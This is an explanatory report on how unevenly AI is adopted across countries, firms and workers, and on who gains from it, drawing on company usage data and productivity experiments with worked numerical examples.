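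A country with a low index for Claude may still use a lot of AI. Suppose a country has 1 per cent of the world's working-age population, 0.5 per cent of Claude use and 1.5 per cent of ChatGPT use. If ChatGPT handles nine times as many requests as Claude, the country's index is 0.5 for Claude but 1.4 for the two together. People may prefer another chatbot because it handles their language better, costs less or came with their phone. A Financial Times headline cited Anthropic's January report for the claim that rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. In a related objection, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the report doesn't support that claim.

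The companies' records also give conflicting evidence on whether countries are converging in AI use. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per head accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 per cent. OpenAI finds that parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up with early adopters. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in its ranking of messages per person in the second quarter.

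The two companies use different statistics, for different products and periods. Anthropic adds up every country's use per head and calculates the top 20 countries' share of that total, so small countries count as much as large ones. If one country has a million adults who each send 10 messages a day and another has 100 million who each send one, the small country has 9 per cent of messages but 91 per cent of the per-head total. OpenAI ranks countries, so a country can move up while falling further behind the leader. It could overtake several others by going from 50 to 60 messages per person while the leader goes from 200 to 300.

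OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries since July 2023. Fast relative growth is easier from a small base, and it can occur while the gap between countries widens. If one country goes from 1 to 5 users per hundred people and another goes from 20 to 40, the first has grown faster, but the gap between them has widened from 19 to 35. The country data also cover only personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), and omit companies' subscriptions and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. If rich countries buy more of these, total use could be diverging while personal use converges.

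### How fast is AI spreading?

Microsoft calls AI "the fastest-spreading technology in human history", ahead of the internet and the personal computer. The claim depends on what counts as adoption and what date is used as each technology's start. Microsoft's figure of 1.2 billion people includes anyone who had ever used an AI tool, whereas counts of early personal computers often record machines sold or households that owned one. Buying a computer was also a large expense, while ChatGPT began as a free website for people who were already online. The internet's start could be dated to the research networks of 1969 or the commercial web of the 1990s. A fair comparison would measure the share of adults in one country who had used each technology in the past month, the same number of years after its first mass-market product.

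Anthropic compares something narrower, how long use takes to even out across American states. Earlier technologies of economic importance took about half a century. In Anthropic's model, the logarithm of each state's usage index shrinks by a constant factor β every three months, which halves it in

half-life in quarters = ln 0.5 / ln β

Anthropic tracks how quickly Claude use is evening out across US states with β, the share of the gap between states that remains after each quarter. Its simplest estimate for August to November 2025 was 0.77, a rate that would halve the gap in about eight months. At 0.99, its benchmark for 20th-century technologies, halving the gap would take 17 years. In January 2026, Anthropic predicted roughly equal use across states in two to five years. By March the pace had slowed, and it predicted five to nine years.

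Even the slower prediction is much shorter than half a century, but it is based on six months of data on one product. Sampling error can also make states appear to converge, because a state whose figure was too low by chance in August will probably look more typical in November. The fall in the states' Gini coefficient from 0.37 to 0.32 is better evidence of convergence, because random errors of a constant size would not lower it.

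### The heaviest users

Evidence on how heavily people use AI comes mainly from companies that sell it. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* calls the tenth of OpenAI's business customers that use AI most each month "frontier firms". In June 2026 these firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. Semafor reported the same figures (Capelouto 2026, *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*), but they came from OpenAI, so the article isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI had earlier published a ratio of 3.5, up from 2 in April 2025, using a different definition of frontier firms.

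OpenAI selects the top tenth of firms again each month, so the rise doesn't show that the firms that led in January pulled further ahead. A firm could enter the group in June because of one large project and leave it in July.

The ratio also gives only a range for the heaviest users' share of all tokens. Suppose firms have equal numbers of active users, and let a typical firm's use be 1. The top tenth then average 8.3. The 35 per cent of firms between the typical firms and the top tenth each use between 1 and 8.3, and the 45 per cent below the typical firms each use between 0 and 1. The top tenth's share of tokens is therefore between 19 and 65 per cent. The same calculation for January gives 15 to 37 per cent. The ratios make it likely that use became more concentrated, but they don't prove it, because the ranges overlap. If use followed a log-normal distribution in both months, the top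 tenth's share would have risen from about 23 to 44 per cent.

Payment records could answer this more directly. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by customers of the expenses company Ramp rose 1.65 per cent in October 2026, and that the top 1 per cent of spenders also spent more. Their share of the total rose only if their spending grew faster than the total.

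Among individuals, OpenAI found that a typical ChatGPT "power user" used seven times as many reasoning tokens as a typical user. A model generates these tokens while working towards an answer. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats them as a sign of productivity and would benefit most if people used more of them.

Anthropic's data also show why tokens are a poor measure of value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but Claude conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report. In general, though, conversations about the best-paid third of work use about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third.

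### Wider adoption, less equal use

Agents are widening the gap between light and heavy AI use. Among work conversations in the June report, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth as many, a difference of at least 15 times. Counting messages can hide this difference. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had one human prompt.

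Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10 per cent of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but how heavily they use it has grown unevenly. The median researcher there produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times for the median employee in a legal role. However, OpenAI's staff are an unusual group, and Johnston, Holtz and their colleagues all worked for the company or were its paid contractors.

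AI use can become less equal as adoption becomes more equal. In a hypothetical example, a rich town and a poor town each have 100 adults. Everyone who chats with AI uses 10,000 tokens a day, and everyone who runs agents uses a million. In the first year, nobody runs agents. In the second, six people in the rich town and one in the poor town do.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the rich town | 40 | 60 |
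| Users in the poor town | 10 | 40 |
| Tokens a day, rich town | 400,000 | 6.54 million |
| Tokens a day, poor town | 100,000 | 1.39 million |
| Share of all tokens used by the seven heaviest users | 14% | 88% |

The rich town had four times as many users as the poor one in the first year and only 1.5 times as many in the second. But it went from using 4 times as many tokens to using 4.7 times as many, and by the second year seven people accounted for most of the use in both towns. The gap could narrow again if agents become as common as chatbots. Codex use is already growing fastest outside its original audience of software developers.

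### Paid plans and smaller languages

Some people would use AI more if their plan allowed it. OpenAI says most of its users pay nothing. On Claude's website, paying customers can use every class of model, and in February 2026 they chose Opus, then the most capable, for 51 per cent of their use. The cheapest subscription that includes OpenAI's Dots agents costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is 0.3 per cent of an annual income of $80,000 but 10 per cent of one of $2,400. People in two countries with the same adoption rate can therefore have access to very different products.

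Language can limit what people get from the same product. Developers have much less text to train on in Burmese than in English, and models generally make more mistakes in languages with little training text. Better language support seems to attract users, and Microsoft partly credits it for the rise in adoption in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, and among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since 2023. These figures don't measure whether users get equally good answers in each language.

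Token counts can also overstate AI use in smaller languages, because software often splits their words into more pieces. A letter that takes 400 tokens in English might take 1,000 in another language. A business paying by the token would pay two and a half times as much for the same letter and would look like a heavier user in the data.

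## Who gains from using AI?

Researchers compare what people produce with and without AI to find out who benefits, because heavier use doesn't necessarily bring larger gains. They usually measure speed and quality at work, which are not the same as income.

### Measuring a gap

The most direct method is to give AI to a random group of workers and compare its effect on people who were weak at the job beforehand with its effect on people who were strong:

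change in the gap = average gain of stronger workers − average gain of weaker workers

Each group needs its own comparison group without AI. Workers selected because they had a bad month usually do better the next month anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect.

As with adoption rates across countries, a gap in output can shrink in relative terms while it grows in absolute terms. Suppose AI raises a novice's output from 10 reports a month to 15 and an expert's from 20 to 28. The expert used to produce 2 times as much as the novice and now produces about 1.9 times as much, but the gap between them has grown from 10 reports a month to 13. If both earn the same fixed fee per report, the gap in their pay grows too.

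Average gains for each group don't show how results are spread within it. Suppose four novices each produce 10 reports without AI, but with it two produce 6 and two produce 20. Their average rises to 13, closer to the expert's, but two of them now produce 14 more reports than the other two. When scores have a maximum, the gap between novices and experts can also narrow simply because experts near the top have little room to improve.

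Gaps between firms are harder to study because researchers can rarely assign AI to firms at random. Instead, they usually compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, and the adopters may already have been growing faster.

### Early trials and an exception in Kenya

In the best-known early studies, weaker workers gained most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of these studies. In one, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained little.

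Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) and cut the time they took by 0.83 standard deviations. People who had done worse beforehand gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants on tasks that suited GPT-4, and found that using it improved the weaker half's performance by about 43 per cent and the stronger half's by 17 per cent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct solution.

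A gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in early 2024 with 5,940 of Alibaba's customer-service agents, all in their first year. About half had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each problem. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a 1-to-5 scale and lowered ratings of the strongest fifth by 0.28. The strongest agents used the suggestions in only 18 per cent of their chats. Using them seems to have led these agents to spend more time in other customers' chats and reply more slowly.

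The estimated gain for the weakest agents may be too high. Among agents with the assistant, the ratings of the weakest fifth rose by 0.80 points between the month before the trial and the trial itself, almost exactly the estimated effect. This suggests that weak agents without the assistant hardly improved. That is surprising, because the researchers picked the weakest fifth by their ratings in the month before the trial. Some of these agents had probably just been unlucky that month, so their ratings should have risen even without the assistant. Two of the researchers work for Alibaba, which developed the assistant.

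Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern in a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, which gave a random group business advice from a GPT-4 assistant. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But the assistant made weaker businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse, while stronger ones may have done over 15 per cent better. If a weak business had earned 100 and a strong one 200, they would now earn about 90 and 230, and the gap between them would grow from 100 to about 140.

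The weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya differed from the stronger ones in which advice they chose to follow. Their questions and the advice they received were no worse. This may explain why the result differs from that in customer support. A customer who wants a refund has a fairly clear problem, and the company has rules for solving it, but a shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get five sensible suggestions and still need to know which one suits the shop.

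All of these studies tested early models. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the well-known productivity studies examined tools that complete a user's text or hold a conversation, so their results may not apply to agents that carry out whole tasks.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models and agents?

Cruces and colleagues ran their own experiment in Argentina from September to November 2025, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, reviewed several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model was newer than those in the earlier trials, but the assistant did not work as an agent.

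Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group. The gap fell to 0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.14, about a quarter of its original size. Scores with AI still varied widely, so the gap didn't narrow merely because everyone reached the maximum.

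Participants then answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so they had learned something while using it. But they still scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the more educated users. The questions came immediately after a task that took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge, so the experiment is a better guide to routine office work than to running a business.

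Most of the evidence on agents comes from usage records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and counted their commits, or batches of changes saved together. The table shows results for agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code. The last column applies the percentage rise to the average for each quarter of developers.

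| Developers, by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Rise after adopting an agent | Implied commits a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 1.3 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 3.2 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 7.5 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 33.5 |

The least active developers gained most in relative terms, as weaker workers did in most of the early studies. The ratio of commits by the most active quarter to those by the least active fell from about 52 to 26, but the absolute gap widened from about 20 commits a week to 32.

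Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its measured effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a 23 per cent rise in commits. Even if busy periods caused that whole rise, they would explain only a small part of the 109 per cent average rise for these agents.

Activity is also an imperfect measure of skill, because a senior engineer who works mostly on private code can look inactive. This may be one reason for the conflicting result in Daniotti and colleagues' study of more than 160,000 developers. According to Cruces and colleagues' review, the study found that experienced developers got most of the gains from AI and early-career developers got little.

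Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, while everyone else did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time.

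Knowing the subject seems to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows which payments a program should flag may therefore direct an agent well without knowing how to write the program.

These success rates don't show who gained most, because Anthropic has no comparison with the same people working without an agent. If novices would otherwise have succeeded 1 per cent of the time and experts 25 per cent, an agent that raised those rates to 15 and 33 per cent would have helped novices more. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and skilled users may get more favourable ratings from the model just because of how they write.

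*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises another study of coding agents, which found that organisations merged 39 per cent more code each week after an agent became the default. Workers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often, whereas less experienced workers had been more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. This reversal fits Anthropic's finding that expertise helps people direct an agent, though accepting more code doesn't prove that experienced workers gained more from it.

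Randomised trials could answer the question better, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower in early 2025. In a later trial, ten of the same programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI would help most.

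The early pattern has held for ordinary chat assistance on well-defined tasks. With agents, less active programmers still gain more in percentage terms, but the most active increase their lead in the amount they produce. Knowledge of the subject still affects whether the work succeeds.

### Firms that use AI and firms that make it

The fixed costs of adopting AI, such as connecting it to a firm's records and training staff, favour large firms at first. Suppose a system costs $50,000 a year and saves $1,000 per worker. A firm with 200 workers gains $150,000, while a firm with 10 would lose $40,000, so it doesn't adopt the system. If the cost falls to $5,000, the small firm gains $5,000 and can start to compete with the large one again.

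*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, builds a model of the whole economy around such costs. In the model, large firms gain market share while few firms use AI, then lose some of that share once smaller firms and newcomers adopt it too. A study of a single year could therefore find that AI raises or lowers concentration, depending on how far AI had spread by then.

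Firms need more than money to adopt AI. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) finds that adoption among firms in 15 OECD countries also depends on workers' education and computing skills and on how much digital technology the firm already uses. If two firms pay the same subscription, the one with well-kept digital records and trained staff may get much more from it.

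*Competition in the age of AI* (OECD, July 2026) uses records on individual firms and separates companies that use AI from companies that develop it. A supermarket that forecasts demand for milk with AI is a user, while a software company that sells AI forecasting systems is a developer. The study also separates generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, from older kinds that mostly predict or classify.

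Among users, adopting older kinds of AI had no significant association with greater market power. Generative AI may create opportunities for smaller firms, but it may also favor firms that already have stronger capabilities. The evidence on generative AI is weaker because the study measures firms' exposure to the technology, and an exposed firm may use it poorly or not at all.

The pattern is different for firms that develop AI. Markups, the ratio of price to the cost of supplying one more unit, grew faster at firms with AI-related patents, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product itself. Industries in which a few firms did most of the AI innovation also tended to have more concentrated sales. Neither correlation proves that AI caused the difference, because a firm that is already becoming more profitable can afford more research and patents.

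AI also lets small teams do work that used to require large ones, which a 2025 OECD paper describes as a way to lower barriers to entry. But new companies may not stay independent. The July 2026 study finds that the market for AI start-ups is lively and attracts plenty of venture capital, but that large incumbents frequently buy the start-ups.

Finding customers can be a bigger obstacle than making a product. After developers adopted agents of the kind in the table, they made 109 per cent more commits but only 20 per cent more releases of finished software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience.

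### Wages and profits

Workers don't automatically receive the value of what they produce. Suppose a firm's output is worth 100 after subtracting the cost of materials and services, and the firm pays 60 of that in wages. If AI raises output to 120 and wages rise to 63, workers are better off, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 52.5 per cent. An experiment that measured only output would show the 20 per cent gain but not how the firm divided it.

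ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* finds that most data through 2024–2025 show little evidence of economy-wide job losses or falling wages. The effects it does find are mostly among entry-level workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The lack of a broad fall in wages is reassuring for that period, but it is weak evidence about the labour share, because wages can hold steady while profits grow. The entry-level effects also complicate the gains for novices found in the experiments, since workers can benefit from an AI assistant on the job only if they are hired.

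Suppliers of AI can take some of the gain too. If a firm saves $100 by using a model and pays $20 for it, it keeps $80 to divide among its owners, workers and customers. If the supplier can raise the price to $70, the firm still gains by buying, but the supplier gets most of the benefit. In Athey and Scott Morton (2025), *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a government that caps one of the suppliers' fees only shifts the profits to another. Regulating both can raise a country's welfare if other policies help displaced workers back into jobs.

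### Countries that lag behind

AI could help poorer countries catch up by giving small clinics and workshops access to expertise they couldn't afford to hire. In the OECD paper *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) also count young workforces and knowledge from abroad among poorer countries' advantages. But they warn that these could matter less than poor digital infrastructure, low education and skills, and limited access to finance.

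A country's mix of industries also affects how much it gains from AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) expects many emerging economies to benefit less in the near term because a smaller share of their output comes from work that involves processing information. A tool that halves the time it takes to draft a contract does more for a country with a large legal industry than for one where most people farm.

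Another OECD paper, *AI meets trade*, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Its summary for SUERF, a European finance forum, applies these figures to the next decade. By the end of that decade, the extra growth would add about 1 per cent to income at the low end and 10 per cent at the high end. Two countries that started with equal incomes and otherwise grew at the same rate would then differ by about 9 per cent, even though both had gained.

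Countries that adopt little AI can still benefit from cheaper imports. If foreign firms use AI to make accounting software more cheaply, a shop that buys it pays less, even if the shop doesn't use AI. But local software firms would face stronger competition, so the paper concludes that countries need strong adoption at home to remain competitive.

The profits from developing AI are likely to be more concentrated than the productivity gains from using it. The OECD expects countries with weak AI industries to become more productive by adopting foreign systems but to capture only a limited share of the profits. How much these countries gain depends largely on whether competition between suppliers keeps prices low. If a firm saves $100 by using an imported model, its country keeps $80 when the model costs $20, but only $30 when it costs $70.

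### Better work, less variety

AI can also improve each person's work while making it more like everyone else's, a loss that only appears when their work is compared. Suppose ten writers each have a different plot that readers would rate 5 out of 10, and a chatbot offers them all the same plot, which readers would rate 7. Each writer does better by accepting it, but if they all do, readers who wanted ten different stories get ten with the same plot.

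Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a milder version of this effect in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Writers who received ideas from a language model wrote short stories that readers rated as more creative, and less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than those written without them.

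Science may have a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who used AI published more papers and received more citations, but AI research covered a narrower range of topics. Scientists who choose AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

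More work doesn't guarantee more variety or better quality. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Readers might still benefit if they can find good books among the extra ones.

### What happens after the experiment

Most trials end before people's skills have had time to change. Suppose a novice resolves 10 cases a day and improves by 2 a year through practice. An assistant immediately adds 5 cases but slows the yearly improvement to 1. A six-week trial would find a gain of almost 5 cases a day. After five years, the novice would resolve 20 cases a day with or without the assistant, and after that would resolve fewer with it than without it.

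AI could also speed up learning. In the customer-support study, agents who had used the assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Other experiments, which Cruces and colleagues cite, found that people did worse without AI after relying on it in place of their own effort. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) combines such effects in a mathematical model and finds that workers can split into high-skill and low-skill groups over time, even though AI at first helps workers at every skill level.

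Employers also respond in ways that a short trial can't capture, because staff, wages and prices mostly stay the same over four weeks. A call centre whose novices perform almost as well as its veterans might hire more novices, stop paying extra for experience, or handle the same number of calls with fewer people. Its competitors could buy the same assistant and cut their prices, which would pass much of the gain to customers.
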